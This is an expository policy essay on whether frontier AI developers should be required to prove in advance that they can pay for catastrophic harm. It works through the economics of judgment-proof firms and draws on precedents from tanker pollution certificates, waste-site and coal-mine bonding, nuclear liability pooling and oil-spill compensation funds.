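# Financial responsibility and bonding requirements for AI developers

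## Why liability fails to deter a developer that cannot pay

A financial responsibility requirement is a legal duty to prove in advance that one can pay for harm up to a set amount. Some version of it applies to oil tankers, waste sites, mines, rocket launches, nuclear reactors and, in nearly every US state, car owners. Depending on the law, a firm can meet the duty with an insurance policy, a guarantee from a bank or surety company, money set aside, or a strong balance sheet. Several scholars and legislators want to extend the duty to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their case starts from the fact that victims can collect only what a company has, however much a court orders it to pay.

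That limit matters more than it did a year ago because the US government has chosen to rely on lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026). A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported that Bessent had also refused to let the government act as a liability shield for AI companies. By mid-October, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had joined Bessent in arguing that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The same article reported that President Trump rejected new safeguards but said the Justice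 Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

The law is unsettled on whether a court would make the developer pay at all. Eastland found few precedents on who is liable for damage done by a rogue AI agent, and both the company that trains a model and the customer that deploys it influence its behavior. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, offered state legislatures a bill that would settle the point, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act). The bill imposes strict liability, which means a defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it was not careless. It covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, and it applies only to catastrophes: 100 or more deaths, 500 or more substantial injuries, over $1 billion of property damage within twelve months, or a significant disruption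 of critical infrastructure. Liability is joint and several, so victims could collect the whole sum from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, and that developer would then have to recover the others' shares from them.

The ARCH Act does not require developers to carry insurance, hold assets or otherwise show that they could pay a judgment. Joint and several liability helps a little, since a rich developer may have to pay damages owed by a poorer one that built on its model. If a company trained its own model from scratch, the Act would make it much easier to win a judgment against that company, but the plaintiff might still be unable to collect.

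### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof when it is unable to pay the damages a court could award. John Summers analyzed what this does to incentives in a 1983 article on the "disappearing defendant", and Steven Shavell gave the problem its standard model in 1986. Let x be what a firm spends on care in a year, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, H the size of the harm and A the firm's assets. Society wants the lowest total of precautions and expected harm, so it wants the firm to minimize

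x + p(x)H

A firm that pays for all the harm it causes faces exactly this sum, which is the economic argument for liability. Bankruptcy, however, caps the firm's loss at A. What it actually minimizes is

x + p(x) · min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two. While assets exceed the harm, the expressions are identical and liability does its job. Once the harm exceeds the assets, every further dollar of damage costs the firm nothing, and it spends too little on care.

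Suppose an accident would do $50 billion of harm, the firm has $10 billion, and a precaution costing $200 million a year would cut the annual probability of an accident from 2% to 1%. The precaution would reduce expected harm from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so society would save $500 million a year by spending $200 million. But the firm can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss would fall only from $200 million a year to $100 million. The firm declines the precaution because it would spend $200 million to save $100 million.

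Suppose the law now requires $20 billion of insurance that pays out before the firm's own assets are used. If the insurer bases the premium on the risk, ignoring overheads and profit, the firm pays 2% of $20 billion without the precaution and 1% with it, a difference of $200 million. The other $30 billion of harm would still wipe the firm out, so the precaution also still saves it $100 million on its own assets. The total saving is $300 million, so the firm buys the precaution. The table adds two variants, one with a flat premium and one with a smaller policy.

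| Required cover | Saving on premium | Saving on own assets | Total saving | Buys the $200 million precaution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | $100 million | $100 million | No |
| $20 billion, priced to the risk | $200 million | $100 million | $300 million | Yes |
| $20 billion, flat premium | None | $100 million | $100 million | No |
| $5 billion, priced to the risk | $50 million | $100 million | $150 million | No |

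A mandate can therefore fail because it requires too little cover or because the premium doesn't depend on the developer's risk. A flat premium fails at any amount of cover. With these numbers, risk-priced cover must exceed $10 billion before the precaution saves the firm more than it costs, and must reach $40 billion before the firm's saving matches society's $500 million.

The firm would never buy such a policy voluntarily. Uninsured and careless, it faces an expected loss of $200 million a year. With $20 billion of fairly priced cover, it would pay $200 million in premium and $200 million for the precaution, and still face an expected loss of $100 million. The policy would cover claims that the firm can already escape through bankruptcy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) concludes that judgment-proof firms will insure only under a mandate. Cristian Trout works for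 an AI insurance company, which has a commercial stake in that conclusion, although the company did not fund the research.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, the fall in care that follows when someone else bears the loss. If the harm is $20 billion instead of $50 billion, the uninsured firm still saves $100 million by halving the risk, so it would pay $80 million for a precaution that did so. If the same firm has $20 billion of cover at a flat premium, it saves nothing by halving the risk and would not pay for the precaution at any price. In that case the mandate has made the public less safe. Trout describes how insurers can counter this with deductibles that leave the policyholder part of the loss, premiums that follow each firm's conduct, monitoring, safety conditions in the contract, and refusal to pay after gross negligence. Nearly all of these depend on the insurer being able to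 see how careful the firm is. On Trout's account, insurance reduces harm only if these measures increase care by more than the cover reduces it.

The effect of insolvency also depends on the liability rule. The example assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took the precaution would owe nothing even if the accident happened, so the precaution would spare it the full $200 million of expected liability, which equals the precaution's cost. Insolvency therefore weakens deterrence more under strict liability, the rule in the ARCH Act, than under negligence. Negligence has this advantage only where a court can determine afterwards how much care was due, and Eastland notes that there is little precedent on that for AI developers.

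The risk of insolvency can also encourage precaution. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that a firm near insolvency gets its precautions at a discount, because it might otherwise have lost the money to victims. In the example, the discount is tiny. Spending $200 million on precautions leaves the firm with $9.8 billion to lose instead of $10 billion, which at a 1% risk is worth $2 million a year. Trout follows Shavell in concluding that the effect shrinks as accidents get rarer, so it does little to deter catastrophes.

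The evidence that liability fails to deter firms that cannot pay comes mostly from studies of environmental harm, and nobody has comparable data for AI. Trout cites work by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) on long-term hazards and by Judson Boomhower (2019) on drilling, and interprets Boomhower's work as showing that an insurance mandate can improve outcomes.

### Whether AI developers could pay

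How far the problem extends to AI companies depends on A. In 2025, Trout assessed the main developers against a sudden liability of $20 billion. The largest single insurance policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars, and a few companies combine several of them. Trout takes $20 billion as the most coverage any one firm can buy on the commercial market, and therefore as the largest sum for which compulsory insurance could make a difference.

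Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a large judgment, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and annual revenue on the same scale. Trout was much less sure of the start-ups. The assets of Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere were mostly software, know-how and staff, which lose much of their value in a bankruptcy. Many of the engineers work in California, which does not enforce non-compete clauses, so they can leave for competitors. OpenAI probably lacked the cash, and its survival would have depended on whether investors put in new money to pay the judgment or forced a fire sale. Trout rated xAI safer because it controlled a large supercomputer and had Elon Musk's backing. But a shareholder is not ordinarily liable for a company's debts, so victims could count only on what Musk chose to contribute.

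Those figures are out of date, Anthropic's most of all. Trout used a valuation of about $60 billion and annualized revenue of about $2 billion. Anthropic now reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its October prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion, which Nolan (2026) reported in the headline of *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes that loss to a revaluation of notes as the company's stock rose, and finds positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and about $131 billion on hand. In November the company offered 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would add roughly $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, and it appears to have gone ahead.

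A $20 billion judgment would take about 15% of that $131 billion. On Trout's test, Anthropic has gone from doubtful to solvent in about a year. But Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, and in a bankruptcy, suppliers with unpaid contracts could press their claims alongside the victims. Anthropic would also have to use its own money, because its insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. In the same prospectus, the company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

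OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge. In November it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), so on paper $20 billion is less than 2% of the company. But in the third quarter it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*) on revenue of $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a higher estimate of the quarterly loss, $13.5 billion, and the company's forecast that it will burn $45 billion in cash this year. At that rate, $20 billion would cover a little over five months. It is also OpenAI's entire current fundraising target, which the company has cut to that figure according to a less established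 source, Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Trout's doubt about OpenAI therefore stands, because the company can pay only as long as investors keep funding it, and a disaster caused by its own model is the most likely thing to make them stop.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose stock market debut set a record, as Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*, notes in passing. That puts a listed company behind it in place of one man's goodwill. If SpaceX keeps xAI as a separate subsidiary, though, victims may find that the parent's assets are out of reach. The ARCH Act would deal with this directly, since it extends liability to any parent with day-to-day managerial authority over the development of the model, while exempting passive investors.

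Even before these companies grew so rich, Trout was surprised to conclude that a shortage of assets was not the main problem with developers' incentives, a view that went against Trout's earlier papers. The argument rests partly on a thought experiment about whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would run their companies much differently if the law made each of them keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. Trout's gut answer is no. Trout sees larger distortions in the overconfidence common among founders and in the race for market share, which rewards precautions that customers notice but not those against rare catastrophes. Trout adds that the standard model includes only present assets. A company that expects enormous future profits would lose those in bankruptcy too, so it may take more care than its balance sheet suggests.

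This last point holds only for damage the company can pay for. Once an accident is big enough to bankrupt the company, its owners lose the same amount whether the damage is $2 trillion or $10 trillion.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston who advocates compulsory insurance for developers, is concerned with accidents of that size. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that the largest harms AI might cause greatly exceed the liquidation value of AI companies, and that judgments above that value add no deterrence. Liquidation value, the amount creditors could raise by selling off a failed company, is the right measure here, and for a firm whose worth lies in its models and staff it could be a small fraction of a trillion-dollar valuation. Weil gives the scale of such harms by citing COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated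 $16 trillion. Anthropic's $131 billion is less than 1% of that loss.

Weil and Trout disagree less than they seem to, because Trout's $20 billion is based on how much cover insurers can supply and Weil's trillions on how much an accident could cost. A developer can pass Trout's test and completely fail Weil's, as Anthropic appears to at the end of 2026. An ordinary policy would also change little for Anthropic. A one-percentage-point cut in the probability of an accident larger than its assets would save it about $1.3 billion without insurance, and $20 billion of risk-priced cover would add only $200 million to that. For the $10 billion firm in the example, the same policy tripled the saving. Trout therefore expects insurers to do much more to reduce judgment-proofness among small frontier developers than among the giants.

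## How firms prove they can pay, and when the proof fails

A law that covers both small AI developers and trillion-dollar ones must specify what each may offer as proof that it can pay. US regulators have faced this choice for decades with ships, waste sites and mines.

### The certificate for oil tankers

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The Act makes shipowners and operators strictly liable for spills and requires them to prove in advance that they can pay. Under the U.S. Coast Guard's *33 CFR Part 138*, a ship over 300 gross tons (a measure of internal volume) needs a Certificate of Financial Responsibility to use US waters, with a few exceptions, such as government vessels. The Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility—Vessels; Superseded Pollution Funds*, which took effect in January 2022, sets the threshold for tankers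 at 100 gross tons. A vessel of almost any kind and size needs a certificate to transfer oil in the US exclusive economic zone for delivery to the United States.

The amount is the sum of two parts. For oil, a double-hulled tanker over 3,000 gross tons must show $2,500 per gross ton, with a minimum of about $21.5 million. The second part covers other hazardous substances and comes from CERCLA, the 1980 cleanup law better known as Superfund. It is $300 per gross ton, or $5 million if that is more, for a ship with such substances as cargo. A double-hulled tanker of 40,000 gross tons therefore needs:

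- 40,000 × $2,500 = $100 million for oil
- 40,000 × $300 = $12 million for hazardous substances
- $112 million in total

The oil part for a tanker of that size was $48 million in the Coast Guard's *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1994). The Coast Guard must adjust the limits for changes in consumer prices, and it set the current ones in *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* (December 2022).

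*33 USC 2716* requires a ship's operator to prove that it can pay up to the Oil Pollution Act's cap on its liability. Nobody estimates how much damage the particular ship could do. The cap does not apply if the owner was grossly negligent, and state law can impose additional, unlimited liability. The certificate therefore guarantees payment for only part of the cost of the worst spills.

An operator can get its guaranty from an insurer the Coast Guard accepts, or from a parent or affiliated company. It can also self-insure by showing that its working capital and net worth are each at least as large as the required amount. Any other method, such as a letter of credit, needs individual approval. For self-insurers, the Coast Guard counts only assets in the United States but subtracts liabilities anywhere in the world, so that claimants don't have to pursue property abroad. A fleet owner needs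 to show only enough for the ship with the highest required amount, which would be too little if two ships had accidents at once. A self-insurer whose finances no longer meet the requirement has five days to report it.

Up to four insurers can share one guaranty, but each must pay a percentage of every dollar owed. The Coast Guard does not let them divide the cover into layers, because if the insurer of the bottom layer went bankrupt, those above it might owe nothing.

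The certificate has force because claimants can sue the guarantor directly. The guarantor can use any defense the shipowner would have had. It can also argue that the owner caused the spill through willful misconduct, or that the claims exceed the guaranteed amount. It cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that the owner broke the insurance contract, for example by missing a premium. The Royal Gazette reported that the Coast Guard made one guarantor, a Bermuda scheme called First Line, pay $300,000 to remove a ship stranded off Honolulu, in what is believed to be the first order of its kind. The ship's owners could not be found and were thought to be in bankruptcy.

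A ship without a certificate may not use US waters. The Coast Guard can turn it away from port or detain it there, and the government can seize it. When the current system began, owners also risked fines of up to $25,000 a day under each of the two Acts, according to the UK P&I Club's *Circular 2/95* (1995).

### When the established insurers refused

Almost no insurers were willing to issue the guaranties the rule required. Most oceangoing shipowners buy pollution cover from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers controlled by the owners. The clubs had issued guaranties under older US law and under an international convention with much lower limits, but they refused under the 1990 Act because they feared that American courts would make guarantors liable without limit. West of England's *OPA 90* (1994) told the club's members that its board would not submit to direct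 lawsuits from pollution claimants. Since the clubs had a near monopoly on affordable cover, many in the industry expected trade with the United States to halt.

The Coast Guard called the fear that guarantors would face unlimited liability unsubstantiated. The Act exposes owners to unlimited claims in some cases, but it limits a guarantor's liability to the amount of its guaranty. The Coast Guard concluded that other guarantors would offer coverage, and it held tankers to a deadline of December 28, 1994.

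By then two new schemes were ready. First Line could guarantee up to $300 million per owner and its rival Shoreline up to $395 million, both with help from Bermuda reinsurers, according to the UK P&I Club. *Letters of credit sunk OPAClub* (Garfield, 1994) reported that a third scheme, OPAClub, collapsed because shipowners could not or would not set aside the money for the bank letters of credit it required. Shoreline's representatives later told Brewer, in an interview for Lloyd's List, that the expected "train wreck" never came. They had an interest in promoting their company, but tankers did keep calling at US ports. Three of the clubs' managers also helped to found a new, separate guarantor, SIGCo, in November 1996, according to the UK P&I Club's *US Oil Pollution* (1998).

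The newcomers could offer guaranties cheaply because they took on little risk. The clubs still insured the spills, so a guarantor lost money only if a club refused a claim, perhaps because the ship was unseaworthy, and the owner then failed to pay the guarantor back. According to Maritime Reporter (1994), First Line charged tankers $0.50 per gross ton a year plus $0.25 to $0.40 per gross ton for each voyage, depending on the ship's age. A 40,000-ton tanker making ten voyages a year would therefore pay $120,000 to $180,000 for a $60 million guaranty, or 0.2% to 0.3% of the amount guaranteed. Age is at best a crude sign of risk, so this was close to a flat premium. Shoreline says it has since replaced its fixed tariff with individual pricing for each owner.

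The guarantors' own finances were the weak point. Shoreline's reinsurer had a backup policy that paid if a club denied cover, but not if cover had ended because the shipowner was insolvent. Extra premiums over two years would have had to cover such a loss. The UK P&I Club's *Circular 4/97* (1997) described another newcomer, Arvak, as having little capital and relying almost entirely on reinsurance.

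AI companies could make the same threat the clubs made, that a mandate would stop the industry because nobody would insure it. The tanker case is evidence against taking that threat at face value. It is weaker evidence that new insurers would appear for AI, because the tanker guarantors had $500 million of existing club cover beneath them for each ship, and no frontier model has comparable cover.

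### What each form of proof is worth

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives operators of hazardous-waste sites more options. Its rules under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (40 CFR Part 264, Subpart H) require the operator to estimate the cost of closing the site safely and to guarantee that sum by any of the methods below.

| Form of proof | Who holds the money | What it costs the firm | If the firm goes bankrupt |
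| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust fund | An independent trustee | The whole sum, usually in annual installments | What the firm has paid in is safe; the remaining installments may never come |
| Surety bond | The surety, which pays only if the firm defaults | An annual premium, and often collateral | The surety must still pay or do the work |
| Letter of credit | The bank, which pays when EPA demands it | An annual fee and less room to borrow | The bank must still pay |
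| Insurance | The insurer | A premium | The policy stays in force |
| Corporate financial test | The firm | Little more than accounting and an audit | EPA has no separate fund to draw on |

The trust fund looks like the safest, but it fills slowly. Each year the firm pays

(CE − CV) / Y

where CE is the current cost estimate, CV the current value of the fund, and Y the number of years left to pay. If closure will cost $10 million and the firm fails after three of ten payments, the trustee holds about $3 million plus interest. A surety bond or letter of credit covers the full amount from the first day. The issuer can cancel, but it must give 120 days' notice, and if the firm has not found a replacement within 90 days, EPA can collect. An insurance policy is about as good, provided the insurer isn't a captive, one owned by the firm it insures.

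The financial test is by far the cheapest form of proof for a company that can pass it. The company needs tangible net worth, which excludes assets such as goodwill and patents, of at least $10 million and at least six times the costs it is vouching for. It must also either have an investment-grade bond rating or meet certain accounting ratios and have working capital of six times those costs. A company that stops qualifying has until 120 days after the end of its fiscal year to provide another form of proof. By then its finances may be so weak that no bank or surety will back it, so the test works least well for the companies most likely to default.

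The same rules require sites to carry liability coverage for injuries to third parties, which is closer to what AI legislators have in mind. The minimum is $1 million for each sudden accident, and $3 million for each gradual accident at landfills and similar sites. EPA set these minimums in 1982 and has not raised them, so they provide little deterrence.

### A deposit as large as the possible harm

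In a 1990 article on "flexible assurance bonding", Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed a much stricter rule, under which a firm would deposit an assurance bond before starting a risky activity. The bond would equal the best current estimate of the worst damage the activity might do. It would earn interest, and the firm would get it back in stages as evidence accumulated that the worst case had not happened or would be smaller than feared. If damage occurred, the bond would pay for it. To get its money back, a firm would therefore have to fund the research that would show its activity to be safe, whereas under ordinary liability the victims have to prove harm.

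In Shavell's model, the deposit makes the firm's assets at risk equal to the harm, which removes the judgment-proof problem. The regulator doesn't need to know how likely an accident is, and there is no moral hazard because the firm's own money is at stake.

The usual objection to the bond is that it ties up too much capital. Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy argued in 1993 that many firms could not raise the deposit, and that a regulator holding so much money might be tempted to find reasons to keep it. The bond is especially expensive relative to insurance when disasters are rare. If r is the return investors expect from the firm, i the interest on the deposit, p the annual probability of an accident and H the harm, the bond costs (r − i)H a year, while fairly priced insurance costs pH. In the earlier example, the harm is $50 billion and the probability is 2%. With r at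 12% and i at 4%, the bond costs $4 billion a year and the insurance $1 billion. If the probability were 0.1%, the insurance would cost $50 million a year, but the bond would still cost $4 billion. The firm in that example had only $10 billion, so it could not post the bond and would have to stay out of the business.

A defender of full bonding could answer that a firm unable to cover its worst case should stay out of the market until it has better evidence. This would be a licensing rule that favors the richest companies, and legislators would have to want that result. A bond set at a fraction of the worst case would cost less but would bring back part of the incentive gap.

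### When coal companies vouched for themselves

Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a coal mine operator must restore the land and guarantee the cost before mining starts. States may accept the cheapest proof, a self-bond, which is a company's promise to pay out of its own funds. To qualify, the company needs an A bond rating, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States, and it must meet other conditions. Its self-bonds may not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the country, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

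The three largest US coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Together they had pledged $2.3 billion in self-bonds, according to *Now is the time to end self bonding*, a report by the Western Organization of Resource Councils, an advocacy group. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* counted $3.86 billion of self-bonds nationwide at the time. According to the Interior Department inspector general's *Investigative Report of Coal Self-Bonding in Wyoming* (2018), Peabody had certified its financial health to Wyoming only weeks before it filed, and the inspector general investigated whether the company had submitted false information.

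Wyoming had the most to lose. In settlements that the bankruptcy courts approved, the state took priority claims of about $61 million against Alpha's $411 million of self-bonds there, $75 million against Arch's $486 million, and $127 million against Peabody's $728 million, or about 16 cents on the dollar overall. Taxpayers avoided the bill that critics had feared because the companies survived and kept mining. Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with third-party guarantees when they came out of bankruptcy. If all three companies had shut down, Wyoming would have had priority claims of $263 million to cover $1.6 billion of reclamation work.

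In *Self-Bonding* (2016), the National Mining Association accused environmental groups of fabricating a problem, and pointed out that the 1977 Act expressly permits self-bonding and lets states decide whether to accept it. But the federal regulator's director, Joe Pizarchik, had already recommended in May 2016 that states accept no new self-bonds, Insurance Journal (2016) reported.

GAO sided with the critics, finding that states struggle to judge a company's financial health and whether it still qualifies for self-bonding, and to get a replacement bond once it doesn't. Among the energy and mining activities GAO compared, federal rules allowed self-bonding only for coal. GAO asked Congress to consider abolishing self-bonding for coal, and the Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed. By 2017 self-bonds had shrunk to $1.2 billion, or 12% of the guarantees regulators held for coal mines.

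Third-party guarantees had problems too, because the amounts were often wrong. From July 2007 to June 2016, regulators seized more than 450 guarantees from operators that had not restored their land. The money was enough in about 52% of cases and too little in 22%, and in the rest the regulators did not yet know. Some mines had polluted water in ways the estimates did not include. In Utah, the state recalculated the cost for one mine and asked for another $195,000, but the operator was already bankrupt and never paid. Legislators who set an amount for AI accidents will have much less information than mining engineers, who can measure a hillside before anyone digs it up.

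### An AI developer's balance sheet as proof

A frontier developer that asked to self-insure because of a trillion-dollar valuation would be offering worse evidence than the coal companies did. The rules for coal mines and waste sites both limit self-insurance based on tangible net worth, and most of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation would not count. Anthropic would do better. If all of its roughly $131 billion on hand were tangible net worth, EPA's six-times rule would let it self-insure about $22 billion, and the coal rule about $33 billion. The real figures are lower because its liabilities would be subtracted first.

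Letting AI developers self-insure is less reckless than the coal record suggests. A coal company must pay to restore its land whether or not anything goes wrong, and the payment comes due when mining stops, which is often when the company is failing. An AI developer that fails for ordinary commercial reasons may owe accident victims nothing, so most bankruptcies of self-insured AI developers would leave no accident victims unpaid.

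Victims of an AI accident, however, could be worse off than Wyoming was, because the accident could scare off the company's customers and investors. Wyoming could also put pressure on its mining companies, which needed state permits to keep digging. People injured by an AI system could not apply such pressure, and would ordinarily wait for payment with the unsecured creditors. A regulator could reduce the risk that they go unpaid by counting only cash and similar assets and checking them every quarter, but a company can spend cash quickly, as OpenAI does.

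### The mandate that EPA never carried out

Congress can also require financial responsibility without the requirement ever taking effect. Section 108 of CERCLA treats ships and industrial facilities separately. For ships, it sets the amount in dollars, and the Coast Guard enforces the requirement through the tanker certificate. For facilities, Section 108(b) told the executive branch to choose the industries and set amounts "consistent with the degree and duration of risk". Claimants can also sue a ship's guarantor from the start, but under Title 42 of the U.S. Code they can sue a facility's guarantor only if the facility's owner is bankrupt or beyond the reach of the federal courts.

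The 1980 Act gave the government three years to name the industries it would regulate first, and allowed rules from the end of 1985. In 1986 Congress cut the phase-in period from as much as six years to at most four, according to amendment notes in the U.S. Code. EPA named its first industry, hardrock mining for metals and similar minerals, in July 2009, after environmental groups sued and won. The groups had to go to court again to get a proposed rule. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, approved a timetable in January 2016, and EPA published the proposal in January 2017.

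A year later, under a new administration, EPA decided not to issue a rule. In its final action, published in February 2018, the agency said that modern mining practices and existing state and federal programs had already reduced the risk that taxpayers would have to pay for cleanups. EPA also relied on its own estimate that the proposal would have cost the industry $111 million to $171 million a year and saved the government about $15 million a year.

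The Idaho Conservation League and other groups challenged the decision. They argued that "risk" in section 108(b) includes danger to health and the environment, while EPA had considered only the financial risk to taxpayers. They also said EPA had played down evidence of pollution from modern mines. In July 2019 the D.C. Circuit ruled for EPA, because the statute did not define "risk" and EPA's interpretation was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this kind of deference to agencies' interpretations in *Loper Bright* (2024), but said that earlier rulings based on it still stand.

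EPA's cost comparison counted the cleanup bills that the government would avoid, but not the value of the extra care that a requirement encourages, which is hard to estimate in advance. An agency that leaves out this value when considering a requirement for AI developers will tend to find the rule too expensive.

After hardrock mining, EPA considered rules for three more industries: chemical manufacturing, petroleum and coal products, and electric power. In December 2020, forty years after the Act, it decided not to issue rules for them either.

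## Who pays for losses above the insured amount

Every form of proof of financial responsibility covers losses only up to a set amount, and an accident can cost more. For AI developers, commercial insurance is probably available only up to about $20 billion per firm. In industries that already face this problem, different parties pay for losses above the insured amount. Other reactor operators pay for nuclear accidents, the companies that receive the oil pay for spills from ships, and the government pays for commercial spaceflight accidents.

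### Reactor operators pay for one another

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the owners of commercial reactors liable for nuclear damage to the public, and caps what they owe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the money comes in this order:

1. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million, the most the market offers.
2. Every covered reactor then owes a retrospective premium, a payment collected from every firm in an industry after one of them has an accident. The 95 reactors, including the one that failed, owe up to $158 million each, or about $15 billion together.
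3. A 5% surcharge on those premiums brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Above that the owners owe nothing, and Congress decides whether victims get more.

The insurance is cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of the cover. The retrospective premium is owed only after an accident and is capped at $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting $158 million for each reactor would take more than six years.

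Only the first layer, private insurance, has ever paid claims. When a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, private insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and litigation totaled about $71 million, and the last case ended in 2003. The Fukushima disaster, by comparison, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the Congressional Research Service puts the liability limit for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States at $47.8 billion.

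Reddy, in a commentary on AI liability, argues that the shared bill gave each nuclear operator a stake in the others' safety and helped to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspectorate. INPO has enough power that it once got a utility's chief executive fired by sending its unheeded warnings to the board and the federal regulator. But the timing suggests that the shared bill was not the main reason operators created INPO. Congress introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, at no more than $5 million per reactor, and the operators founded INPO only in 1979, after Three Mile Island had put the whole industry's future in doubt.

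*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying the nuclear rules to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. It would also be the only party victims could sue, which would reduce litigation and let insurers commit more money to the industry. Trout wrote the paper before joining the insurance company.

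The cap is controversial. Trout's main defense is that bankruptcy already caps liability, so victims would do better under a cap set well above the developer's assets and backed by compulsory insurance. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it only to make them do less. People who think developers are moving too fast would see that as a benefit. The main defense has also weakened since 2024 because developers have become much richer. A $100 billion cap would once have been far above anything Anthropic could pay, but the company now has about $131 billion on hand, so that cap would benefit it at victims' expense.

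### Oil buyers pay for spills

Most maritime countries, though not the United States, follow two treaties on tanker spills. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention (CLC), the shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit that depends on the ship's size, and must insure that amount if the ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil. For the largest tankers the limit is roughly $120 million. The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds pay for losses above the shipowner's limit. The 1992 Fund raises the total compensation available to about $280 million, and a Supplementary Fund, which only some countries have joined, raises it to about $1 billion. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year finance the Funds, mostly through levies after a spill.

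The tanker Prestige broke up off northwestern Spain in November 2002 and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The compensation limit was lower then, at €171.5 million for all the victims in Spain, France and Portugal, and the owner's insurer supplied €22.8 million of it. Because losses might reach €1 billion, the Fund at first paid only 15% of each assessed claim. The Spanish government compensated many fishermen itself and then claimed from the Fund, which paid it €57.6 million in December 2003 and about as much again in 2006, after raising its payments to 30%. In 2018, Spain's Supreme Court put the damage in Spain at more than €1.4 billion. Spanish courts also held the insurer liable for up to $1 billion, which the insurer contested for years in the English courts.

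Governments agreed on the Supplementary Fund in 2003, and no spill drew on it in its first two decades. The levies probably do little for safety. They depend on how much oil a company receives, so it pays the same whether the oil arrives in a new double-hulled tanker or in one like the Prestige, a 26-year-old ship with a single hull. Large tanker spills have fallen from more than 20 a year in the 1970s to one or two a year, but rules on double hulls and inspections in port explain the drop better than the levies do.

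The closest equivalent for AI would be a levy on companies that buy large amounts of AI services. A levy based only on spending would raise money without rewarding companies that chose safer models. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers pooled funds for AI harm that crosses borders, but sees a conflict between the cooperation they need and an AI arms race. Unlike the oil treaties, an AI fund probably couldn't work without the United States, since most frontier developers are American.

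### Making AI developers pay for one another

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if an AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for the damage, the other developers would have to cover the shortfall. The proposal is based on state guaranty funds, which make surviving insurers pay the claims of one that fails. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman suggests estimating from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These all measure size, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe as much as before unless the formula also included something like audit results.

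Suppose six developers each carry $20 billion of insurance and, as in the nuclear system, each owe up to $10 billion after an accident by any one of them. One then causes $100 billion of damage.

| Source of money | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Insurance of the developer at fault | $20 billion |
| Retrospective premium from the developer at fault | $10 billion |
| Retrospective premiums from the other five | $50 billion |
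| Unpaid | $20 billion |

If the developer at fault goes bankrupt before paying its own premium, the gap grows to $30 billion. The other five may also be short of money, because a disaster this large could drive away customers and investors across the industry.

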